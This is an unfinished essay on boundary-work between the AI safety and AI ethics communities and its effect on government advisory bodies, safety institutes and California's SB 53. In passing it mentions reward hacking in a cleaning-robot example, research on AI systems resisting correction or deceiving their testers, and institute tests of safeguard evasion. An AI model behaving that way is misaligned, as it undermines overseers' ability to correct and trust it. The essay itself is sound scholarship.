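# Boundary-work between AI safety and AI ethics, and its effect on the bodies that advise governments

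## The two research communities and the bodies that advise governments

AI safety and AI ethics are two research communities that study the harm artificial intelligence can do. AI safety researchers work mainly on severe accidents, deliberate misuse and loss of human control, and concentrate on the most advanced systems. AI ethics researchers work mainly on fairness, accountability, rights and the social effects of systems that companies and public offices already use. Members of both communities advise governments, and for several years they have argued over whose advice governments should take.

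An advisory panel has few seats, and the way a government describes its problem may decide who fills them. Suppose a minister wants advice on the risks of AI. If the question is whether a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time) could help someone make a biological weapon, the obvious people to call are machine-learning engineers and biosecurity specialists. If the question is how automated decisions affect people who claim benefits, the obvious choices are lawyers, social scientists and claimants' organisations. Each question frames the problem by implying which harms matter, which evidence counts and who is competent to speak. The names of research fields have a similar effect. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that a discipline's boundaries affect which researchers are regarded as experts and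 which of them join political discussions. Sociologists of science call the effort to draw such boundaries boundary-work.

### What each community studies

The two communities use different vocabularies. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and lack of recourse (having no way to contest an automated decision) came up almost exclusively in the ethics papers. Only the safety papers discussed catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks (planting a hidden trigger in a model) or errors on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

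In a typical safety study, researchers experiment on a model by attacking it, giving it a flawed goal, or tracing its internal computations, and report how it behaves. Because the worst outcomes safety researchers fear have not happened, they also rely on forecasts and theoretical arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. Ethics researchers more often start from a system in use. They compare its results for different groups of people, interview those it affects, or ask who should be held responsible for the harm, and their evidence is mostly documented harm. The two kinds of evidence are hard to combine. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 researchers across both communities, found that those with technical specialities tended to value research on human subjects less than the others did.

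The two communities study many of the same subjects. Both, for instance, study why a model produced a given output. Ethics researchers want an explanation that a rejected applicant could act on, while safety researchers want to monitor and control the model's behaviour. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found similar overlaps in work on misleading benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance.

The two communities also publish in different places. Ethics has two main conferences, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Its researchers publish at general machine-learning conferences and release much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions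 as well as research papers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk shed academia's baggage, and perhaps some of its strengths, by building this community outside universities. An official who chooses advisers by their peer-reviewed publications will probably overlook some safety researchers, and one who looks for hands-on work with the newest models will overlook many people in ethics.

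Neither "AI safety" nor "AI ethics" describes its community well. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object that reserving "safety" for human extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety issue for the people policed. They also object to "ethics" as a name for one side, because longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is a moral priority, is itself an ethical position and has influenced many safety researchers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that "AI safety" cover any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, though they concede that people in the field often use the term more narrowly.

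Many researchers fit both descriptions or neither. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used each field's keywords to sort the researchers behind 6,442 conference papers. Of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. That probably overstates the number who work in both, since one stray keyword is enough to class a researcher as mixed, and the study also found that specialists on the two sides seldom write papers together. Bo and colleagues sorted their respondents by four research areas (technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative) instead of the two labels, to include disciplines that might fall outside both camps.

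### How the two communities formed

Online communities had discussed the dangers of very advanced AI since the early 2000s. Many of their members belonged to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wide audience with his book *Superintelligence*, in which he argues that a machine far more capable than people would be hard to control and could take over the world in pursuit of its goals. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a marked rise in publications on the subject from 2015.

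The technical agenda came in 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recast the worry as a set of engineering problems. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that arises when designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make other mistakes in building the system. A fictional cleaning robot illustrates their five problems:

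- The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean (negative side effects).
- It switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
- It throws away something valuable because it cannot ask the owner about every object (scalable oversight).
- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
- It takes habits that worked in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

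Amodei and colleagues added that they strongly supported work on fairness and privacy. They also thought that talk of superintelligent agents could become needlessly speculative. They therefore kept some distance from Bostrom, and did not oppose AI ethics, in the paper that did most to define technical AI safety.

The ethics community grew out of workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. After more than four years of workshops, the organisers launched a full conference, which met at New York University's law school in February 2018. According to the conference's press release, they expected over 450 people from computer science, statistics, the social sciences, law and policy. One of the two prize-winning papers examined a risk-prediction tool that child protection services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used to screen calls to a maltreatment hotline.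 The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery in 2019 and took the name FAccT after its 2020 meeting.

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) had held its first meeting in New Orleans three weeks earlier, and the two communities shared a room there. Its *Program Guide* (2018) lists an hour on value alignment, including a paper on whether an AI system would resist correction, followed immediately by an hour on bias and fairness under the same chair. The sponsors included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, both concerned with catastrophic risk.

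Relations soured within a few years. In December 2020 Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru said she had been fired, while Google said she had resigned. The paper appeared in 2021, and Roytburg and Miller cite it for the distraction argument, which holds that concern with catastrophic or existential risk takes attention, money or law-making away from present harms. Meanwhile, funding for AI safety was growing. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into effective altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved within the year when the business behind it went bankrupt. That November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then new to AI safety, told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024)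 considers the remark overly pointed but truer than one might wish.

The quarrel became front-page news in March 2023, when ethics researchers attacked an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) soon described an industry divided into several groups. Governments were starting to look for advisers at the time.

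### Three kinds of body

The simplest arrangement is an advisory panel. A minister, a governor or an international organisation chooses the members, usually for a fixed task, and the members write a report with recommendations. They have no power over anyone, and officials can ignore their advice. Whoever commissions the panel normally also writes its remit, which states what it should look at, and so decides how the issue is framed before the first meeting.

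A safety institute is a permanent government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Its staff are hired as public employees, and none of them represent a group or an interest. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, trace this kind of institute to the United Kingdom. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November. The United States also announced an institute that November, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave.

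All three were technical bodies inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They mainly evaluated models, testing them for potentially dangerous capabilities. The British institute, for example, checked whether models could assist cyberattacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, act autonomously in ways people would struggle to control, or give harmful answers when users tried to get round their safeguards. The institutes also did research, drafted guidelines and cooperated with one another. Their resources were unequal. Britain had committed about £100 million and employed dozens of researchers, the American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff, and Japan's planned to rely on other countries' research.

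The institutes took their idea of safety from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit in November 2023. The signatories saw particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, from deliberate misuse and problems of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Critics soon complained that such specialised institutes might neglect fairness and bias, and that they were too close to the companies whose models they tested. Araujo and colleagues defend the narrow mandate, arguing that a small expert team can keep up with the technology while other agencies handle AI within their own sectors. This division of labour is reasonable if those agencies have enough staff and attention from ministers.

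The institutes' lack of legal power still matters. Britain's institute, now the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and governments have set up similar organisations in ten other countries. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the British institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model and relies on goodwill. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might keep new models from it, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Testing in the United States is also voluntary, under the framework that *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described in August. The institutes do have access to their own governments. On 29 November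 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The European Union's AI Office is the only one of these bodies that regulates the AI market as well as evaluating models.

Standards bodies write technical specifications for judging products or how an organisation manages its work. Ministers do not usually appoint the drafters, who are engineers, company employees and other specialists taking part under each body's own membership rules. These bodies used to focus on whether products were safe and worked together, but by 2018 they were also working on ethics. A panel at the first AIES meeting discussed a British Standards Institution guide to the ethical design of robots and thirteen standards projects at the IEEE, the international engineers' association. A standard is not binding by itself, but it gains force when a law refers to it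 or a large customer buys only from firms that follow it.

### How advice becomes a rule: California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have regulated frontier models to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. That September, according to Wiener's office, Newsom convened an expert panel, and the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) published its final report the following June. The contributors wrote as independent scholars rather than on behalf of their institutions.

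Wiener then had a new bill, SB 53, before the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis for legislators, states that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and calls it much narrower than SB 1047. The legislature named the working group in the law's opening findings (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The office of the Governor of California (2025) announced the signing on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of large frontier models must now publish their safety frameworks, report major incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers (StateScoop, 2025). They must explain in the frameworks how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025).

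So a panel with no power of its own supplied much of a statute in about a year, and the law covers frontier models, the subject Newsom gave the panel. It is harder to say how much of the content came from the panel, because large developers had already promised to test their models and adopt safety protocols, and Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as turning those promises into legal duties.

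## What science studies says about contests over expertise

Philosophers spent much of the twentieth century looking for a property that all science has and everything else lacks. Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if observation could refute it. By the early 1980s many scholars had given up the search, but universities and public funders still distinguished science from non-science when they chose what to teach and fund. The sociologist Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked how people draw this line in practice, when jobs, money and authority depend on it. A government office draws a similar line when it chooses its advisers.

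### Three occasions for boundary-work

Gieryn defines boundary-work as scientists attributing selected characteristics to science, such as its methods or values, to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity. The characteristics may well be real, since there is usually more than one true description of a science and people choose the one that suits the contest they are in. Gieryn expected boundary-work when a profession wants to expand into territory that others claim, to monopolise authority by excluding rivals who claim the same title, or to protect its autonomy from outside control.

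The physicist John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the later nineteenth century, was trying to expand the authority of science. British scientists then had few posts and little public money. The churches could keep science out of the curriculum, and many Britons credited the steam engine and the telegraph to self-taught mechanics. When Tyndall argued against religion, he described science as useful and empirical, always ready to check its theories against the facts. But he described it as theoretical and disinterested when he argued against the mechanics, and said it needed no more practical justification than Homer's *Iliad*. The two descriptions are in some tension, but each supported a claim to public money against a different rival.

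Tyndall did not always win. From 1866 he was scientific adviser to the Board of Trade on lighting Britain's lighthouses, and he pressed for more fundamental research. The Board's engineers, who already held high civil office, thought existing knowledge was enough. Officials took the engineers' advice, and Tyndall resigned in protest in 1882.

Gieryn's example of exclusion comes from early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, where George Combe and other phrenologists claimed to read character from bumps on the skull. Combe had a popular reputation as a scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists and their allies argued that religious and political ambitions had spoiled the phrenologists' objectivity, and that phrenological theories were too vague to test. When the philosopher William Hamilton produced measurements that contradicted one of Combe's claims about the brain, Combe replied that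 phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Combe also told his audiences to judge by observing nature for themselves, while Hamilton wanted trained anatomists to decide.

The anatomists won their dispute with Combe. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, the School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Physiological psychologists nevertheless took over some of phrenology's ideas without accepting Combe as one of them. An AI panel could likewise adopt the vocabulary of fairness, or of catastrophic risk, without appointing anyone who works on that subject.

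The case about autonomy concerns a dispute between American scientists and the Reagan administration. Officials feared that the Soviet military was exploiting American research, and in August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering conference. A National Academy of Sciences panel responded in September. It separated basic research in universities from the technology that others make with it, and blamed the leaks on equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. It therefore recommended leaving almost all scientific communication uncontrolled. The panel also told legislators that America's technological lead rested on this same basic research, and hinted that the government should pay more for it. Gieryn remarked that boundary-work does not always succeed, noting that by February 1983 the administration had begun a review of how to control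 such publications.

Gieryn did not accuse any of these people of bad faith, since science really is both pure and applied, and scientists have sincere beliefs as well as careers. He also expected scientists from different disciplines and specialties to argue with each other in the same way, so the concept of boundary-work suits AI safety and AI ethics. Few people would call either field pseudoscience, and the argument is mostly about which one is relevant and rigorous enough to advise governments.

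### How advisers sort science from policy

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, applied the idea to government regulation. *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (Jasanoff, 1987) describes how, when an American agency bases a rule on research, opponents pick the evidence apart and expose its weak points. The regulator then has to rebuild a plausible scientific case, or the rule loses its legitimacy. So people fight over whether each question counts as "science", which scientists settle, or "policy", which officials settle.

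Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990) studies the committees that advise government agencies. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff summarises the book's finding that advisers draw the boundary between science and policy as they give advice, rather than working within one that already exists. When a committee calls a judgement scientific, it protects that judgement from lobbyists. When it hands an awkward choice back to officials as policy, it avoids blame for the result. Both moves preserve the committee's authority, even if no one has established where science ends.

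*Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) learned how much depends on the choice of advisers when it tried to regulate chemicals that might cause cancer. The law required the agency to act before anyone had proof of harm in people, so its staff had to infer the danger from tumours in laboratory animals. They wrote down their assumptions as principles, hoping to make the inference respectable, but every new principle gave critics something else to dispute. The agency used seven principles against the pesticide DDT in 1972 and seventeen against two other pesticides in 1975, and by 1985 the White House science office had a list of thirty-one.

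The agency then sought authority from outside advisers. In 1977 it bypassed a hostile subcommittee of its own Science Advisory Board by taking a proposed ozone standard to a separate panel, led by a scientist known for wanting stricter controls. According to Jasanoff, this did little for the agency's reputation for impartiality. A more damaging episode came in 1983, when congressional investigators disclosed a "hit list" of scientists whom staff had allegedly judged too pro-environment for the board. Outside advisers can lend an agency authority only while people believe it did not choose them for the answers they would give.

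AI advisory bodies face the same problem of sorting scientific questions from political ones. Testing whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen involves value judgments as well as science, because someone has to choose the tasks, the novices and the comparison group, and each choice depends partly on which mistakes seem worse. How much help is too much sounds like a political question. A chair who classes both questions as "technical evaluation" gives them to the engineers on the panel, whatever the other members think.

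Calling a question one of "ethics" can also take it out of experts' hands. In the 2004 presidential campaign, George W. Bush treated embryonic stem cell research as a matter of ethics and "balancing life". Jasanoff (2005), in *Judgment Under Siege*, interprets this as an attempt to move the issue into an area where politicians are acknowledged to have the final say. AI ethics researchers run a similar risk. Much of their work is empirical, but an official who hears "ethics" may assume that it is about values and that ministers need no expert help with it. Jasanoff also argues that governments worry about good science and unbiased experts but neglect the institutions through which experts give advice. On that view, the legitimacy of advice depends a good deal on those institutions as well as on who sits on the panel.

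### Organisations and objects that two groups can share

Most of these accounts describe how boundaries keep people apart. Other scholars asked how groups on opposite sides of a boundary manage to work together.

One answer is to set up a boundary organisation, which Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, describe as an institution that straddles the divide between politics and science, takes its incentives from both and produces something for each. *From science to policy through transdisciplinary research* (Pohl, 2008) reports the political scientist David Guston's finding that such bodies let information cross the boundary while keeping it stable. The arrangement is under most strain when something goes badly wrong. *When boundary organisations fail* (Brandmayr, 2020) examines the aftermath of the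 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, and describes how scientists in such situations deny responsibility by separating themselves from policymaking, while victims contest the separation.

Britain's AI Security Institute only partly fits Guston's description. It answers to a minister and needs the respect of the researchers it hopes to recruit, but it also depends on the goodwill of AI companies, which have no obvious place in a scheme that includes only science and politics.

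The other answer is that groups can work together through a shared object. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) studies a natural history museum in Berkeley that Annie Alexander founded in 1908. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for theories about evolution and habitat. The amateur collectors liked camping and wanted to preserve California's wildlife, the trappers wanted money, and the university wanted to serve the state. The museum worked even though they never agreed on what it was for.

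Star and Griesemer attribute this partly to Grinnell's strict methods, which collectors could follow without caring why specimens had to be labelled in a particular way, and partly to boundary objects. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, yet stable enough that all of them recognise it as the same thing. One was California, which had the same outline on the collectors' maps of trails and campsites as on the biologists' maps of ecological zones. Others were species and the forms that collectors filled in for each animal. Star and Griesemer also point out that groups can settle their differences by coercion or by silencing someone. A smooth collaboration therefore does not prove that everybody had a say.

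"AI safety" could be called a boundary object, since someone who fears human extinction and someone who fears a wrongful arrest can both ask for safe AI, and a minister can promise it to both. The term's breadth helps governments sign declarations. It would also explain why people argue over whether the term should cover bias, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose, because whoever defines the term benefits from everyone else's support.

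The argument is too strong if it rests on ambiguity alone. Star later complained that people who borrowed the concept had concentrated on flexible meaning and neglected its other parts, especially the working arrangements that let groups move between a loose shared version of the object and their own precise ones. By that standard the phrase "AI safety" is a weak example, because two groups can both use it without working together. The safety frameworks that California now requires large developers to publish are a better candidate, because a company's engineers, a state official and a hostile academic can each use the same document for a different purpose.

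### Networks of experts, and advice that people will use

Governments also turn to experts because they are confused, which is the starting point of Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue on expertise in international politics. Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, tests for judging evidence, and a policy aim.

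The network gains influence when a crisis or an unfamiliar technology leaves officials unsure what is happening and even what their own interests are. Officials ask specialists, who explain the causes and in doing so rule some options out. Members of the network then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view of the problem can outlast the crisis. Specialists sometimes start this process themselves by publishing an alarming result. Haas thinks their influence has limits. Leaders may consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to spread the blame if it fails, and powerful states can ignore them.

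AI safety researchers who work on catastrophic risk look fairly close to this definition. AI ethics researchers share many values but probably agree less about method, because they come from more varied disciplines. Haas also requires that members of an epistemic community withdraw from the debate if the facts undermine their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. This condition is hard to check here, because a forecast of a rare catastrophe can go for years without contrary evidence, and a campaign against unfair systems seldom depends on a single causal claim.

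The evidence for the theory also has a weakness. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most of the research had looked only at groups of scientists, and one case at a time. A single case in which a government did what experts recommended cannot show that the experts were the reason. Haas had asked researchers to compare countries where the network was active with countries where it was not, and to compare policy before, during and after its activity.

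Experts who gain access to officials still have to give advice that people will accept. Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, argued that scientific information is likely to affect decisions when the people concerned find it salient, credible and legitimate. Information is salient if it bears on a decision that someone has to make, credible if people believe the facts and the reasoning, and legitimate if they think that whoever produced it was fair to their interests and values. Raising one of these often lowers another. For example, if a government keeps company staff off a testing panel so that campaigners will trust it, engineers might dismiss the panel's results because nobody on it has worked with the newest models.

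Guston and William Clark later took part in a study of an international network of agricultural research centres. *Toward a general theory of boundary work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010) reports that the arrangements for stakeholder participation, governance and boundary objects were especially important. This finding may not fully apply to advice on AI, because farmers can refuse to plant a crop that fails, while a minister may take years to learn that the advice was bad.

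### Whether some people really do know more

These studies do not establish whom a minister should believe. Gieryn's account of the Edinburgh dispute would read much the same if phrenology had turned out to be correct. The anatomists had a professional interest in excluding Combe, and they were also right about phrenology. Similarly, a researcher who says that a rival community lacks technical knowledge or evidence may be both defending a position and telling the truth. Gieryn (1998), in *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science, but an adviser can still be badly wrong about a particular question.

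Harry Collins and Robert Evans, themselves sociologists of science, argued in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) that their field had been so successful in opening technical decisions to more people that it could no longer say how far to extend participation. They proposed treating expertise as real and acquired through experience, with or without a degree. They distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough to add to the work of a specialism, from interactional expertise, which is enough to talk intelligently with its practitioners but not to do the work.

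Collins and Evans's best-known example was a group of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, whose land received radioactive fallout from Chernobyl in 1986. Government scientists gave poor advice because they ignored what the farmers knew about local soils and grazing. Collins and Evans concluded that the farmers belonged in the technical discussion because of what they knew, not because they were affected or were citizens. Everyone else could have a say in the political part of the decision. Applied to AI, this test limits the authority of both communities. A person whose benefits an algorithm has stopped may know better than any engineer how the system fails, but that doesn't qualify them to judge whether a model can design a toxin. Nor does skill with models qualify the engineer to judge how a welfare office works.

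Jasanoff and Brian Wynne, the sociologist who had studied the farmers, replied in 2003. They mainly argued that Collins and Evans began too late, after someone had already decided what the question was. In their view, institutions decide which knowledge is relevant, and citizens take part to challenge that decision and hold experts to account, as well as to contribute facts. In *Technologies of Humility*, published the same year, Jasanoff asked governments to examine how they frame a problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and who loses, and what they can learn.

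The reply to Collins and Evans is convincing about remits, because a minister cannot use their test to decide which question to put to a panel. It is much less convincing once the panel has a definite question, because some people are then better able to answer it, and the test is at least a rough way to find them.

### Expectations that could turn out false

A more damaging objection is that boundary-work can describe any outcome after the fact, so it does not explain why one outcome occurred rather than another. If a panel has no ethics researchers, one can say its organisers excluded a rival. If it has several, one can say they were borrowing legitimacy, and if it declines to discuss bias, that it was protecting its autonomy. Gieryn's admission that boundary-work can fail helps a little, because it separates the attempt from the result. A better remedy is to state beforehand what each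 idea leads us to expect of AI advisory bodies and what would count against it.

| Idea | Expectation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary-work as exclusion | When a government narrows a body's remit to frontier models, the share of members who study fairness, rights or social effects falls. | The mix of members stays the same, or it narrowed before the remit did. |
| Ideas without their authors | Bodies take up an excluded community's subjects without appointing its researchers. | Those subjects enter the work programme only when specialists in them join. |
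| Sorting science from policy | Chairs and agendas affect a report more than the number of seats each community has. | Reports follow the balance of members, whoever chairs and whatever the agenda. |
| Boundary organisations | An institute that loses the support of ministers or companies changes its programme to regain it. | The programme survives a new minister, or a company's refusal to share models. |
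| Boundary objects | Mixed groups agree on general statements about safe AI and split when they have to write a test or a threshold. | They fight equally hard over the general statements, or agree easily on the tests. |
| Epistemic communities | After a shock, a network's advice spreads fastest to governments where its members hold posts. | Governments without such members adopt the same policies just as fast. |
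| Credibility and legitimacy | A small technical body meets objections from the groups it leaves out, and officials then use its advice less. | Officials follow its advice just as often, however loud the objections. |
| Kinds of expertise | Members with first-hand experience of a system correct factual errors that other members miss. | Their presence makes the report more acceptable but changes none of its findings. |

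The expectation about remits is the easiest to check and to misread. A minister who worries mainly about biological weapons may write a narrow remit and choose a narrow membership for that same reason, in which case the wording of the remit did not affect who was chosen. Comparing one body's membership before and after its remit changed, with the same officials making the appointments, would give much better evidence than comparing two bodies that differed from the start.

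Comparing chairs with headcounts is harder, because drafts and minutes are often confidential. Where they are public, one can look for recommendations on subjects missing from the original agenda and see who added them. Even headcounts need care, because a panel's balance can depend on how one classifies people who belong to both communities.

Some of the ideas also compete. If Haas is right, officials were uncertain, and a network of safety researchers taught them to see frontier models as the problem. If the remit mainly determined who was chosen, officials had settled on frontier models for reasons of their own, such as national security or industrial policy, and safety researchers fitted that focus. The membership list would look the same either way, so deciding between these explanations requires knowing who was advising the government, and in what capacity, before anyone wrote the remit.

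## How the two communities draw the line, and how deep it runs

Most of the arguments that AI safety and AI ethics researchers use against each other appeared in public between late March and the end of May 2023, in two open letters and a reply.

### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, published the first letter in March. Its central demand, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), was that all AI laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on one quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories quoted OpenAI's remark that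 developers might at some point need independent review before training future systems, and said that point had arrived.

The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper over which Google and Timnit Gebru had parted ways. The paper's four listed authors, Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter within days. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but called these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, posted by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are real and present, and follow from what people and corporations do with automated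 systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also said that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter's priorities benefited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors included the Musk Foundation. Mitchell said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

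Goudarzi (2023) reported the second letter on 30 May, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The March letter had told the companies to stop, but the May statement demanded no particular action, which probably made it easier for the heads of two leading companies to sign. In Gieryn's terms it was a bid for expansion, because governments already keep scientific advisers and large budgets for pandemics and nuclear weapons.

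### Speculative, self-serving and ideological

When ethics researchers call existential risk speculative, they are trying to exclude it from the evidence that governments should act on. Critics fear what Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice", in which people whom AI already harms must wait for help until someone has dealt with a danger that may never arrive. The charge of speculation is about evidence, while whether attention to one danger delays action on the other is a separate, empirical question about laws and budgets.

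Safety researchers reply that they cannot wait for a catastrophe to study it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that mainstream AI researchers demonstrate what a system can do, while safety researchers have to show what nobody can make it do. Safety researchers also have to judge a system by its worst case. If a model behaves well in 99.9% of tests, a mainstream researcher reports that figure, but a safety researcher needs to know about the other 0.1%. Since nobody can ethically run an experiment that might destroy a civilisation, the evidence will always be indirect, and Navaie concludes that the field needs its own, stricter rules for accepting a claim.

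This is an unusual defence of autonomy, because Navaie wants outsiders to do more checking. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack test of its main claim. Ten papers coded by one person cannot establish a rate (the upper confidence limit for the share citing such a check is 28%), but the finding gives the critics some support.

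Safety researchers have also moved from argument to experiment. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, examines how they make the idea of a rogue AI concrete by building small-scale models of the danger, stress-testing systems, or proving that a behaviour can occur. Such an experiment can refute the claim that no model would ever deceive its testers, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a model would do so in ordinary use, or of what would happen next. The word "speculative" therefore describes forecasts of extinction better than it describes the laboratory work.

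Talk of extinction could plausibly serve the companies. A product that could end civilisation must be very powerful, and its makers may look like the only people able to control it. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, looked for such reasoning in 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI had written that it needed to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address the technology's effect on society, and that advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". Google considered self-regulation and co-regulation the most practical approach in the vast majority of cases. Anthropic and Google compared AI with hazardous or transformative technologies, such as nuclear power, and all three companies presented themselves as the ones to manage AI.

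The companies also talked about harms other than catastrophe. Google's documents covered bias and misinformation as well as deceptive systems. De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility across developers, users, governments and civil society, and left it unclear who would answer for a particular harm. That vagueness can protect a company whatever the harm. The study's search terms included "trust", "transparency" and "accountability" as well as "safety", so the companies' idea of safety may look broader than it is. Public documents also cannot show whether officials believed the companies.

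The charge fits the May statement better than the March letter, whose main demand would have cost the companies money. A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but does not make it false.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres took the argument about motives further in 2024. They grouped seven movements, among them transhumanism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL, and traced them to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that these ideas drive both the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do almost any intellectual task) and the fear of it. Their argument is an attempt at exclusion, much like the Edinburgh anatomists' attack on the phrenologists' motives.

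One reply is that a belief's origins do not determine whether it is true. Another is that the label groups together people with opposite aims, since some hope to build AGI as fast as possible and others hope to stop it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider it an oversimplification to say that all safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism, and they warn against attributing malicious intent to the field's founders.

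Gebru and Torres also made an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers test a product against a stated purpose, and AGI has none, so nobody can specify the tests that would show it to be safe. Navaie, writing in defence of safety research, concedes much of this, agreeing that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system. Gebru and Torres would therefore build only systems with a defined purpose, whereas Navaie would make safety claims easier to audit.

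Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues offer better evidence about the community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that the community's forums, career advice and prize competitions reinforce one another. A newcomer might come across the idea of existential risk on a forum, choose a career because of it, and then compete for a prize offered by people who already accept it. Members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, and bring their moral convictions as well as their technical claims. De and colleagues read the study as a warning of monoculture, in which people in a field hear too few outside objections.

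The warning is reasonable, but most new specialisms start as small groups of people who read and hire one another. Knowing whether AI safety is unusually closed would require a similar study of AI ethics, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that nobody has done one.

### Too vague to use, too small to count

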